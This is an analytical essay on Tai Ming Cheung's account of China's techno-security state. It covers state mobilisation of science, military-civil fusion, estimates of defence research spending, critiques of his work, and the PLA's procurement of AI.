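# Tai Ming Cheung on China's Techno-Security State and Military AI

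## What does Cheung mean by a techno-security state?

Tai Ming Cheung is a scholar of Chinese security and technology policy. He directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) and is a professor at UC San Diego. Before entering academia, he reported for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* from 1988 to 1993 and then advised companies on political and business risk. His 2009 book *Fortifying China* dealt with the country's defence industry. *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) examines how the whole Chinese state has organised development, innovation and security since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. In a UC San Diego interview about the later book, also titled *Innovate to Dominate*, Cheung called the defence industry "only one element of a broader set of issues". The 2022 book grew out of a decade-long research project that the US Department of Defense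 funded.

### The concept and its vocabulary

Cheung uses "techno-security state" to mean a state that organises economic development, innovation and national security as one effort to gain power. The policy brief *Inside China's Techno-Security State* (Cheung, 2022) formally defines it as an "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regime" that puts technological, defence and security capabilities first. Such a regime's leaders see threats growing, and domestic groups that favour security have strong influence over them.

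Economic development supplies the money, factories and skilled people that innovation and national security depend on, and Xi's government plans it with military and security goals in mind. Innovation is the capacity to create new technology, especially technology that matters for security and long-term competitiveness. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, a short chapter drawn from the book, Cheung includes intelligence, internal security, cyber operations and surveillance in national security alongside the armed forces, so the concept covers police camera networks as well as missiles.

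Cheung's definition is hard to test in one respect because it includes two causes, the perception of threat and the pro-security groups. A government that built the same laboratories and arsenals for prestige or profit would not count as a techno-security state. Showing that fear drove China's build-up therefore requires separate evidence of what its leaders believed.

The concept also covers less of China than the name suggests. In *Book Talk*, a podcast interview, Cheung (2022) estimated that the techno-security system, meaning the organisations that produce strategic, dual-use and defence technology, made up less than 10% of GDP. He counted state funding, financial investment, the defence industry, and sectors such as aviation, shipbuilding and space. He regards the rest of the economy as ordinary commerce that threatens nobody.

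Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. An earth-observation satellite, for example, can be used to survey crops or look for warships. Military-civil fusion, a national strategy in China since the mid-2010s, is the sharing of technology, money and talent between the civilian and military sectors. A simple example is planning a high-speed transport network to meet the army's needs as well as those of passengers.

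Absorption-based innovation means acquiring foreign technology and knowledge, then adapting and producing it at home. Original innovation means developing new technology through a country's own research. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) gives examples of both from the Mao era. Most Chinese engineers then worked by imitation, for example by taking foreign equipment apart to copy it. The teams building nuclear weapons and long-range missiles had to do mainly original work because they could not get the foreign technology. Work can be original in this sense even if other countries already have the technology, as they did with the bomb when China began work on its own.

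### The argument of *Innovate to Dominate*

China faced no emergency when Xi took office. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, another paper drawn from his book, Cheung points out that the outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, thought in 2012 that the balance of international forces favoured peace, and that no single shock then overturned this judgement. The idea of what counted as danger changed with the leader. Xi had made his career in the provinces, his concerns were domestic and party matters, and the collapse of the Soviet Union haunted him. He ranked internal, political and emerging threats above foreign armies, so he would never think China safe enough to attend to growth alone.

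Chinese leaders from Deng Xiaoping to Hu put development first. Xi ranked security at least as high, and said in 2015 that "Security guarantees development, and development is the goal of security." The connection is plainest in technology, because a foreign government can interrupt the development of a country that relies on imported components. Washington demonstrated this in May 2018 with sanctions on ZTE, a leading Chinese technology company, which Cheung calls a major wake-up call for Beijing. In the papers drawn from the book, he lists four lines of effort: a national security state, innovation-driven development, a stronger military, and military-civil fusion. In the policy brief, he adds a fifth, economic securitisation, which means insulating the economy from disruption abroad.

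Cheung offers two explanations. He traces Xi's turn to domestic fears, but he also concludes that alarm about the outside world since the late 1990s, and about the United States in particular, has been a principal driver. These are compatible, because Xi's fears may explain the timing of the turn and the rivalry may explain its growing scale. But they should be kept separate, because they imply different answers to whether an easing of American pressure would slow the programme.

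In what Cheung calls the SAMI model, the state chooses a small number of technologies, puts them under the top leadership, and moves the country's best people and institutions onto them. He credits the model with China's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It worked in a poor country because concentrated effort made up for scarce resources. Cheung also acknowledges that officials often pick the wrong winners and that competition and transparency are weak. Heavy funding has offset these faults in recent years, so he expects the model to do badly when the economy does. IGCC's *Innovate to Dominate*, the institute's summary of the book, describes state-led mobilisation as "a winning formula so far" but says "the sternest test" is still to come.

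That test is competition at the frontier. A country that is catching up knows the technology can be built, and often has an example to examine. At the frontier, planners can't know which line of research will succeed, so concentrating resources on a few targets is much riskier. In Cheung's paraphrase, the official Chinese view is that copying and re-engineering "will never get us to the front". The government wants China to be a world-class original innovator by the first half of the 2030s, and Cheung thinks this requires a fundamental overhaul of how the country organises, rewards and governs research.

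Spending on basic research, which seeks knowledge rather than a product, gives some idea of how far China has to go. In *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Cheung (2023) put it at around 6% of Chinese research and development spending in 2020. The share was 17% in the United States and 13% in Japan in 2017, and 21% in France in 2016. Beijing's five-year plan set a target of 8% by 2025, with total research spending rising 7% a year. Meeting both targets would multiply basic-research spending by almost 1.9 in five years but leave its share at about half the American level. Cheung thinks defence laboratories probably made the shift earlier than civilian ones, because Western sanctions had cut them off since the end of the 1980s.

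### What open sources can and cannot show

Cheung works largely from Chinese leaders' speeches, five-year plans, defence white papers, and military newspapers and journals. These are good evidence of priorities, responsibilities and dates. For example, they show that Xi made military-civil fusion a national priority in 2015, that he became head of a new commission for it in January 2017, and that the leadership approved a formal strategy in March 2018.

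They are much poorer evidence of what the strategies contain. Beijing has not published the 2018 document. It also keeps secret its Military Strategic Guidelines and the equipment plans that follow from them. The guidelines set out how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, should prepare for future war. To describe them, Cheung relies on a 2015 white paper, which he treats as a public outline from which officials had removed anything sensitive. Details occasionally become public. When the PLA dissolved its armaments department, the department's newspaper ran a farewell article that mentioned a twenty-year development strategy, a ten-year outline and three five-year plans. The article showed how the planning is layered, but not which weapons are in the plans.

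Official silence is also hard to interpret. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 drops the phrase "military-civil fusion" but keeps a long list of measures for joining the civilian and defence economies, so merely counting uses of the phrase would wrongly suggest that the policy had lapsed. According to The China Project's *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, a magazine review of the book, Beijing began concealing its fusion work in 2019 because of American pressure.

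### Estimating what China spends on defence research

Defence research spending is the clearest example of a figure missing from the public record. The official defence budget covers personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, but most research spending falls outside it. That money goes through SASTIND, the state agency for the defence industry, as well as special weapons programmes and subsidies to arms firms. In his 2023 testimony, Cheung therefore estimated research spending by subtraction.

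He started from a 2014 study in *Science* by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao. The University of Nottingham's *China's reform of R&D budget management doesn't go far enough* explains that the study was possible because Beijing had recently begun to require annual reports from central agencies.

1. In 2011, 71 central agencies accounted for 44% of the central government's spending on science and technology.
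2. Eight security-related agencies, among them the defence ministry, SASTIND and the Ministry of State Security, disclosed nothing. Cheung assigns them the remaining 56%, or about Rmb 110 billion ($17 billion).
3. The official defence budget that year was Rmb 601 billion, and 110 divided by 601 is 18%.
4. Some of the hidden money went on things other than defence, so Cheung lowers the figure and puts defence research at "around the mid-10s" as a percentage of the official budget.

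The second step assumes that all the undisclosed spending belonged to those eight agencies, and the fourth assumes that the PLA and SASTIND received most of it. Cheung does not say how much they received, but a result of 15% implies about Rmb 90 billion, or four-fifths of the hidden sum. The eight also include the space administration, two nuclear bodies and the offices for state secrets and encryption. If these and the Ministry of State Security received half, the estimate would fall to 9%. The calculation also treats all science and technology spending as research and development, which is a narrower category. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because arms firms have raised money since the early 2010s from bonds, bank loans and government investment funds, and little of that would appear in a central science budget.

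The official budget is also a poor denominator for the 18% figure, because most research money sits outside it. If the Rmb 110 billion is added to the budget, research comes to 15.5% of the combined total. This figure is fairer to compare with the Pentagon's, whose budget includes its research money and whose research share Cheung thought was a little lower than China's. The official budget also leaves out other military spending. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimate that the total for 2019 was 1,660 billion yuan, against an official 1.2 trillion. Their change of method lowered SIPRI's previous estimate for that year by 142 billion yuan, which in nominal terms is more than the Rmb 110 billion Cheung was trying to apportion.

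The most serious weakness of the data is their age. They come from 2011, the year before Xi took power, so they describe the system he inherited. The official defence budget has more than tripled since then, to Rmb 1.91 trillion in 2026, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. Sun and Cao's 2023 book chapter, *Funding*, used agency data for 2011 to 2020 and found that central research money had become more dispersed, which is a reason to doubt that the 2011 split still holds. Cheung calls his calculation rough. It supports a guess that defence research cost about Rmb 100 billion in 2011, but not an estimate for today.

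### What reviewers objected to

The fullest scholarly criticism comes from Richard Bitzinger of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Reviewing *Innovate to Dominate* in *The China Quarterly*, Bitzinger (2023) called the chapter on military-civil fusion easily the best but warned that the book is dense. He also doubted that China's methods are new or unique to China, since the Manhattan Project was the same kind of state mobilisation, and Japan, South Korea and Brazil all built industries by absorbing foreign technology. Cheung can accept most of this, because he dates the Chinese method to the 1950s himself and uses "techno-security state" as a general category that includes Russia and the United States. He claims that Xi's China is distinctive in the scale of its effort and its attempt to coordinate the parts.

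Bitzinger's remark that under Xi "everything is a priority" is more damaging. If concentrating effort explains the early successes, spreading it over many projects should make it less effective. In the 2022 podcast, Cheung still said that the S in SAMI stood for "selective" and that the model has to pick a small number of programmes. By 2025 he had changed the word to "strong" and written that selectivity was no longer a core characteristic. China is now far richer and can pay for more projects at once, but Cheung's model also depends on the attention of the top leadership, which is as scarce as ever.

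There is little disagreement about the obstacles to military-civil fusion. Bitzinger takes his evidence from Cheung's book, in which Cheung quotes Xi complaining in 2015 that the policy lacked ideas, coordination and management. Chinese professionals tend to spend their whole careers inside one bureaucratic system, and Cheung warns that without real integration "a fragmented techno-security state will be severely handicapped". He thinks Western governments have exaggerated the threat from fusion, and likens sweeping American controls to taking a sledgehammer to a bent nail.

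Bitzinger also fears that Xi's personal control could "severely retard innovation", especially in AI, robotics, cloud computing and advanced chips, where progress depends on people taking technical risks. Cheung calls the concentration of power in Xi the gravest risk to the techno-security state, because subordinates who fear a leader seldom disagree with him. Yet he also counts Xi's backing as an asset, since officials who neglect the leader's own strategy can expect to suffer for it. Such fear helps get a known design built on schedule, but is much less useful when an engineer has to report that a favoured project is failing.

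A less substantial review, Karki's *Innovate to Dominate*, by a master's student in New Delhi, faults the book for assuming that top-down methods will keep succeeding and for giving too little space to corruption, bureaucratic inefficiency and foreign reactions. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with Cheung's warnings about the frontier and about Xi. Cheung does address foreign reactions. For example, he calls American blacklists of Chinese entities "a useful but reactive and limited defense", because the listed firms and institutes disguise themselves and find other routes to the technology. The criticism about corruption is stronger, since Cheung mentions it only once in his 2023 testimony, alongside monopolies, as an obstacle that defence industry reforms are supposed to remove.

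## How does the Chinese state mobilise science and technology, on his account?

Cheung calls the state's approach the SAMI model, short for "Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation". China used version 1.0 from the 1950s until Xi took power, and Xi has been building version 2.0 since. Both versions have a party commission at the top and depend on the state being able to move people and money wherever it needs them. They differ in how much China can afford and in what its leaders expect from the rest of the world.

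### From the bomb to the 995 programme

In the mid-1950s China began a crash programme, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. In 1962 its leaders set up the Central Special Commission to oversee these projects. Cheung points out that the bureaucracy was badly fragmented even then, and that mobilisation was easier because China was on a war footing and its leaders could readily justify it. Mobilisation also worked better for design than for production, since China produced few of the strategic weapons it had learned to design.

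Deng Xiaoping drastically cut funding for strategic research when he turned the country towards economic growth. Even high-level initiatives such as the 863 programme, a state plan for high-technology research, had very small budgets. Strategic research revived after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. Chinese leaders concluded that the attack pointed to a grave danger and launched the 995 New High Technology Program, a set of urgent weapons projects meant to keep American forces at a distance. These included anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. The programme continued after the emergency had passed. In his 2023 testimony, Cheung listed the 995 leading group first among the most important organisations in Chinese weapons development and noted that it has its own five-year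 planning cycle.

The 995 programme is the best evidence for Cheung's claim that fear drives mobilisation, because one can date the shock and list the weapons that followed. No shock as clear preceded Xi's turn to security. Cheung also dates the model's shift from selectivity to strength to the 995 programme. This shift makes the model less useful as an explanation, because strength is the intended result of selecting projects rather than a method in itself. The state also still selects projects, and deciding which ones count as national tasks is one of the main jobs of the science commission that Xi created in 2023.

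### What changed under Xi

In Xi's first term, his planners assumed that China would remain part of a peaceful, globalised world and keep its access to advanced countries' technology. Cheung thinks this assumption began to collapse in 2017. That year the first Trump administration declared that the United States was in a great-power competition with China, and Chinese leaders concluded that they faced "great changes unseen in a century". At first they used the phrase for opportunities as well as dangers. By May 2023 Xi was telling the national security commission to adopt "extreme thinking", an expression he used several times that year and then dropped.

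According to Cheung, version 2.0 now rests on three premises:

1. The world order is deglobalising.
2. Militarised competition between great powers, with the likelihood of regional war, has become a dominant force.
3. China is permanently losing its access to Western science and technology.

These assumptions are Cheung's interpretation of the leadership's thinking, and the third goes further than the official line. In September 2022 a reform commission chaired by Xi adopted a resolution that still paired technological self-reliance with international scientific cooperation. Beijing may have included cooperation for foreign readers. But if the government expects to keep some access to foreign research, it has good reason to keep absorbing it while it can, and Cheung himself says China still does this alongside original research.

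### Party command

In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to replace four government leading groups. The premier had chaired the most important of these, so the reform moved authority over science from the government to the party. Cheung sees this as an almost complete return to the Cold War arrangement, though the commission oversees a far larger and more commercial system than the one that built the bomb. The commission's official tasks are to set research strategy, strengthen party leadership over science, choose major projects, and coordinate the national laboratories and civil-military research.

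The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, a materials scientist by training who spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. The Ministry of Science and Technology is its secretariat and drafts the plans. The commission then has to get competing agencies to agree on them before the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, approves them, though Xi has the final say. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led jointly by the party secretary and the governor, to give science a priority it has seldom had in provincial planning.

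Cheung had to piece much of this together. The authorities did not announce the commission's first meeting, and he learned from a report by Beijing's municipal science committee that it had met three times by early 2024. Apart from Ding, the only member he could confirm was the minister of natural resources. The science minister has said that the commission approved several national projects, but only one, on deep-earth and mineral resources, was public. This is good evidence that the commission exists and meets regularly. It is not known whether it has ever overruled a powerful ministry, which would be a real test of central command.

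The commission deals mainly with civilian research, while the 995 group handles defence research and the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission handles dual-use technology. A technology such as AI falls under all three, so Xi's reforms may have moved some of the old rivalry between ministries up to the level of party commissions.

### From military-civil fusion to national strategic integration

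National strategic integration goes further than military-civil fusion because it tries to coordinate whole strategies for the economy, science and defence so that they serve the same ends. Xi first mentioned the idea in 2017, at a meeting of the fusion commission, but it stayed obscure until he raised it with military delegates at the National People's Congress in March 2023. He wanted joint work on strategic research projects, faster progress in emerging technologies, a more resilient defence industry and larger strategic reserves. He also asked for closer coordination of economic and defence construction, and support for the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027.

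Preparation for war is a common theme in the list. Cheung thinks one aim is to let the armed forces use civilian transport and communications immediately in a conflict, and that Russia's war in Ukraine has made this more urgent. He sees China's response to Covid as an early test of the same system.

Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, counted how often five official outlets used the Chinese phrase for the programme. They averaged fewer than 20 mentions a year between 2017 and 2021, then published 127 in the first nine months of 2023. He thinks the earlier quiet was deliberate, because Beijing had learned from foreign criticism of military-civil fusion not to publicise the programme. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that the programme is advancing hard to refute, since both publicity and silence can count as evidence for it. The jump in 2023 mostly shows that editors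 were following Xi's speeches.

The organisational evidence is better, and comes from a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University who wrote that the fusion commission also designs and supervises the new programme. This suggests that Beijing has extended fusion rather than replaced it. Cheung calls integration "bigger, bolder, and broader". Beijing has issued no major policy document on it, so outsiders can confirm that Xi's stated aims are broader, but not that his officials are achieving more.

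### The new whole-of-nation system and its consortia

The new whole-of-nation system governs how the state assembles and funds research teams. Under the older system, planners usually gave a project to a single research organisation within one industry, and the state supplied the resources. Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites argue that this arrangement does not suit quantum technology or AI, which need specialists from many fields. Under the new system, organisations from different industries compete for places on a project, and planners seek commercial as well as state funding. Managers of the Chang'e 4 lunar mission, for example, accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry. The party endorsed the approach in October 2019, the pandemic delayed it, and Xi's reform commission set out the details in September 2022.

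Innovation consortia do much of the work. About two dozen operate at the central level, in fields such as industrial software, advanced materials and new energy. One of them works on carbon fibre, a light, strong material that manufacturers use in aircraft. Cheung does not trace the history of any single consortium, but he describes the route that those of this rank follow:

1. Central agencies decide which national need the consortium should meet and arrange for its creation.
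2. They put a state-owned enterprise with strong research in charge.
3. Universities, research institutes, local state firms and private companies join as core members and work on the problem with the lead enterprise.
4. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which supervises the central government's companies, oversees the arrangement.

Cheung does not list the carbon fibre consortium's members or give its budget or results. He also does not say how the partners divide the work, who owns an invention, or whether a private company could refuse the assignment. Under a 2021 law, the state is supposed to encourage partners to share results and risks "in accordance with market mechanisms", but it is unclear how far that applies when the state has chosen the task and the leader.

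Other consortia exist mainly to turn university research into commercial products. Local actors also organise thousands of looser groups at provincial level and below for their own commercial reasons.

### Paying for original innovation

Cheung describes a system that has long been good at absorbing foreign technology and is now adding original innovation. China spent 2.6% of GDP on research and development in 2023, close to the 2.7% average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States spent 3.45% and Japan 3.44%.

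These totals make China look closer to the frontier than it is, because China spends a much smaller share of the money on basic research. If the shares of 6% in China and 17% in the United States still held in 2023, basic research was about 0.16% of GDP in China and 0.59% in the United States, nearly a fourfold difference. Even if China reached Beijing's 8% target, the American figure would be almost three times as high.

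Since 2010 China has been adding what Cheung calls big science projects, large research facilities in fields such as particle physics and astronomy, much faster than before. It invested in 33 of them between 1960 and 2010, and he expected the total to reach the mid-70s by the end of 2025, about four times the earlier rate of growth. Chinese estimates put the US total at around 60. Cheung thinks only a handful of the Chinese projects are world-class and the vast majority lag well behind foreign ones, so the count is a better measure of China's willingness to spend than of scientific quality.

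Cheung expects China to need at least another one to two decades to build a world-class system of original innovation, because it still has to develop the universities, laboratories and scientists. Counting from his report in late 2025, that means 2035 to 2045 at the earliest. Beijing would therefore meet Xi's 2035 target for making China a strong scientific power only at the most optimistic end of Cheung's range. China may progress faster in emerging fields, where no country has an established lead, and Cheung says this is a key reason Beijing invests heavily in them.

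### Rival agencies and unused research

The weakness Cheung cites most often is poor coordination. Scores of ministries and agencies compete within the Chinese research system. He testified that they almost certainly fight hard over the five-year plans, because a place in a plan secures money for years. The 2023 reforms settled some of these disputes and started others. The science ministry became the secretariat of the new party commission but lost control of the high-technology industrial zones to the industry ministry. Many scientists resent the science ministry because officials with little scientific expertise control their funding.

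Research and industry also remain poorly connected, so companies fail to turn many results into products. Since 2023, Xi has responded by promoting "new quality productive forces", his term for high-technology industries such as electric vehicles and humanoid robots. Cheung expects quicker returns from these industries than from basic research.

Progress in manufacturing has been uneven. The Chinese Academy of Engineering found in 2019 that China trailed the world's leaders in 15 of 26 industrial sectors. A 2023 update, which Cheung also cites, projected that civilian aircraft, robots and advanced machine tools would be among the world's best by 2030, but that the five sectors with the widest gaps, including aircraft engines and agricultural equipment, would still be behind.

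Corruption gets much less space. The 2025 report mentions it only in discussing Jin Zhuanglong, a defence-industry veteran who became industry minister in 2022 and lost the post at the end of 2024, reportedly over suspected corruption.

### The techno-security officials

Jin belonged to what Cheung calls the techno-security faction, officials who made their careers in the defence industry or in buying weapons. Cheung counts four of them in the 24-member Politburo chosen in 2022 and treats their promotion as a sign of tighter central control over strategic technology. He describes their share as nearly 20% (it is 17%) and the highest ever.

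Two of the four have since fallen from power. Zhang Youxia ran the PLA's armaments system from 2012 to 2017 and later became second only to Xi in the military hierarchy. The authorities announced an investigation of him in January 2026 and removed him from the Central Military Commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). In September the leadership expelled him from the party, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee, and sent his case to military prosecutors. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists accusations that include disloyalty, forming cliques and taking bribes for promotions.

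Ma Xingrui, a former space-industry official and former party secretary of Xinjiang, came under investigation in April 2026. The party expelled him in July on corruption charges that included favours over appointments, according to Reuters' *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026).

The other two are still in office. Yuan Jiajun, who spent much of his career in the space sector, was still party secretary of Chongqing on 30 November 2026, according to local coverage in 凤凰网's *袁家军在两江新区调研持之以恒推进全面从严治党工作并接待群众来访* (2026). Zhang Guoqing, a former head of the arms maker NORINCO, became a vice-premier in March 2023 and took on the leadership of Shanghai as well in December 2026, according to the official biography in Xinhua's *上海市委主要负责同志职务调整 张国清兼任上海市委书记* (2026). Cheung mistakenly lists Zhang as party secretary of Guangdong, but the biography shows that he held that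 post in Liaoning in October 2022.

By Reuters' count, Ma was the third sitting Politburo member to fall since 2025, so two of the first three came from Cheung's four. Three names drawn at random from the 24 would include at least two of that group about 6% of the time. Three cases are too few to show that Xi was targeting defence technologists, and Zhang Youxia's fall has another explanation. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) places his expulsion within a long-running purge of military officials.

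The removals are evidence against a faction, if the word means people who protect one another. Cheung shows that the four had similar careers, but not that they acted together. His claim about central control holds up better, since a leader who can remove the second most powerful man in the armed forces plainly commands them. But that command helps develop technology only if the leadership appoints capable people. Both cases involve the abuse of appointments, which suggests that some people got their posts through connections or money. The published accusations do not mention failed weapons or research, so we can only guess at any technical damage.

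### Competition outside the centre

Touring Shanghai in November 2026, Zhang Guoqing called for research to reach production faster, a weakness that Cheung also describes. He also called for a unified national market and stronger action against "involution-style" competition, a problem that Cheung's model largely leaves out, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026). In China, "involution" means rivalry so intense that companies copy one another and cut prices until hardly anyone makes money.

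This suggests a different explanation of China's industrial success. Beijing names a favoured industry, provinces and cities back their own firms, and private companies compete to survive. The best become very good, and the country pays for many failures. If Chinese industry advances this way, the two dozen central consortia matter less than the thousands of local ones, to which Cheung gives only a few lines.

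Each explanation may be right for different technologies. A hypersonic missile has one domestic buyer, so competition for customers can do little to improve it, and a central programme is the obvious way to build it. Electric vehicles have millions of possible buyers. Cheung includes them among the products of Xi's industrial strategy, but does not show that central mobilisation made them successful rather than competition between manufacturers. Dual-use technology is the difficult case, because the army may need products from companies that became good at making them by competing for civilian customers.

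## How far has this system got in military AI and semiconductors?

In his 2023 testimony and his 2025 report, Cheung treats AI and semiconductors as two strategic technologies among several. He names both, along with quantum information, as obvious candidates for national strategic integration, but gives neither its own section. He lists the fields where China is beginning to catch up with the United States as nuclear fusion, quantum computing and communications, hypersonics and high-performance computing, leaving out both AI and semiconductors. His discussion of military AI is mostly about the armed forces' intentions and the hardware they have displayed.

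### Intelligentization and the 2027 goals

Cheung used three terms to explain the PLA's modernisation to Congress's advisers. Mechanization refers to industrial-age warfare, in which large, low-tech ground forces do most of the fighting. Informatization means smaller, more mobile forces that fight using information networks. Intelligentization means building forces and operations around AI and related technologies, such as cloud computing and quantum information, with more use of autonomous and unmanned weapons.

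The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for progress on all three together, although the terms sound like successive stages. In 2023 Cheung thought the large majority of PLA units were still mechanized. This is a serious handicap, because software that identifies targets needs sensors to supply the data and networks to carry it.

Chinese officers seem to be aware of the problem. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, as well as senior officers' public statements. They found that the PLA wants AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Much of the work involves combining information from different domains, moving data between units and getting several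 AI agents to cooperate. Many decision-makers are starting to recognise that this will be hard and may give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. Military journals are much better evidence of what officers are discussing than of what their units can do.

The next deadline is the PLA's centenary in 2027. Chinese leaders announced the target in late 2020 without explaining it, and Cheung wrote five years later that they still had not clearly specified the goals. He relies instead on the military objectives Xi gave the 2022 party congress, which include stronger strategic deterrence, better joint command, and faster development of "unmanned, intelligentized combat capabilities". Cheung reports no numerical targets for these, so the PLA could declare success in 2027 almost regardless of how good its AI is.

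### The September 2025 parade

Cheung's boldest claim about results is that the Beijing military parade marking 80 years since Japan's defeat showed the defence industry "decisively shifting" from advanced imitation to original innovation in every sector. He thinks it also showed that many programmes were in or near full-rate production. The exhibits most relevant to AI were the GJ-11, an uncrewed combat aircraft that can accompany piloted ones; the AJX-002, a large uncrewed underwater vehicle; and various ground robots.

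A parade is decent evidence that a country can build an airframe or a hull. But a drone on parade doesn't have to recognise a target, keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, or avoid hitting the piloted aircraft beside it. Those abilities depend on software, crews who have trained with the drone, and commanders who trust it enough to use it. Spectators cannot see any of this or tell who designed the drone's chips.

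The GJ-11 was not new either, since Army Recognition dates its public debut to the National Day parade of October 2019. Cheung's list covers "new and significantly improved" weapons, so he may have meant an improved version, but he doesn't describe the improvements. He also attributes the range of weapons at the parade directly to Xi's attention. Yet work on hypersonic and stealth weapons goes back to the 995 programme, more than a decade before Xi took power, so part of the parade came from an older version of the system Cheung describes.

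Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, is more cautious. She concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because outsiders lack systematic and reliable information. She finds visible uses of AI in unmanned systems, but thinks AI-assisted battlefield command is a long way off. Because the PLA lacks experience of war, she expects it to use simulations to train its people and to generate data for a future "command brain".

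### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices reveal more about software than military parades do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, all at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and a language model to find the requests, then read a large subset themselves, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

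The PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, determine satellites' orbits and estimate structural damage from drone images. It also asked for a deepfake system that would collect material in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos. Many requests concerned ships and submarines, which fits Cheung's testimony that Taiwan has been the main focus of Chinese war planning since the early 1990s.

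The PLA also wanted decision-support systems, which gather information and help a commander choose what to do. The CSET researchers think these systems are especially appealing in China because the PLA distrusts its officers' judgement. Nouwens suggests there may also be a political motive, with the leadership turning to AI-assisted command to bypass disloyal generals if corruption persists at high rank. This is speculative, though the fall of Zhang Youxia makes it easier to believe. Such a move could also defeat its purpose. Nouwens lists a shortage of trustworthy data among the main obstacles, and officers who hide bad news from their superiors would make that shortage worse.

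Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. The researchers found no major weapons systems among them and think many were for experiments or prototypes. They did not know whether the resulting products worked or whether any unit adopted them. They chose not to count requests by task, and they included some doubtful cases, such as space "algorithms" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them, so the study will be hard for others to check. It is still strong evidence of demand, because thousands of purchasing requests are hard to explain if intelligentization is only a slogan.

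More recent notices show which models the PLA wants. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives details of the military purchasing records that the committees examined:

- In October 2024 the PLA sought GLM, a family of models from the Beijing developer Zhipu, for a military office network.
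- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access. The project named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax.
- In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where the model was to support "intelligent attack". A separate notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

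These notices describe intended purchases, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the models available to the PLA are now very capable. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It was comparable at this to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, which is a reason to read their conclusions carefully. But NIST, the US standards institute, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The PLA therefore has access to AI close to the frontier for cyber operations, whether or not it can use it well.

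### How civilian AI reaches the armed forces

The public evidence mostly shows the PLA buying civilian AI through tenders. A reader who relied only on Cheung would instead expect party commissions and state-led consortia to bring it into the armed forces.

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 awards with a published value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%).

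The researchers then examined the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Together, these companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. Old defence organisations still took 11 of the top 15 places among individual suppliers, and Army Recognition reads the study as showing that state conglomerates and their institutes dominate by value. Private firms supply more than software and parts. Defense One (2025) highlights Tengden's TB-001, a drone similar to the American Reaper, which the CSET researchers counted among the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

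Some of the apparently private firms probably have state connections that they don't disclose. CSET's data is also biased because it comes from public tenders, which only cover open purchasing. If the 995 group gives secret AI projects to chosen institutes, those projects won't appear in the data. The central bodies Cheung describes may therefore matter a great deal for major weapons and much less for the software that ordinary units buy.

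McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the growth in new suppliers. It may have helped, since one of its aims was to make it easier for civilian firms to compete for defence contracts. If so, Beijing changed the rules of a market and let companies compete, which is a much looser form of mobilisation than Cheung's model describes. The market is also still not fully open, because many tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest companies.

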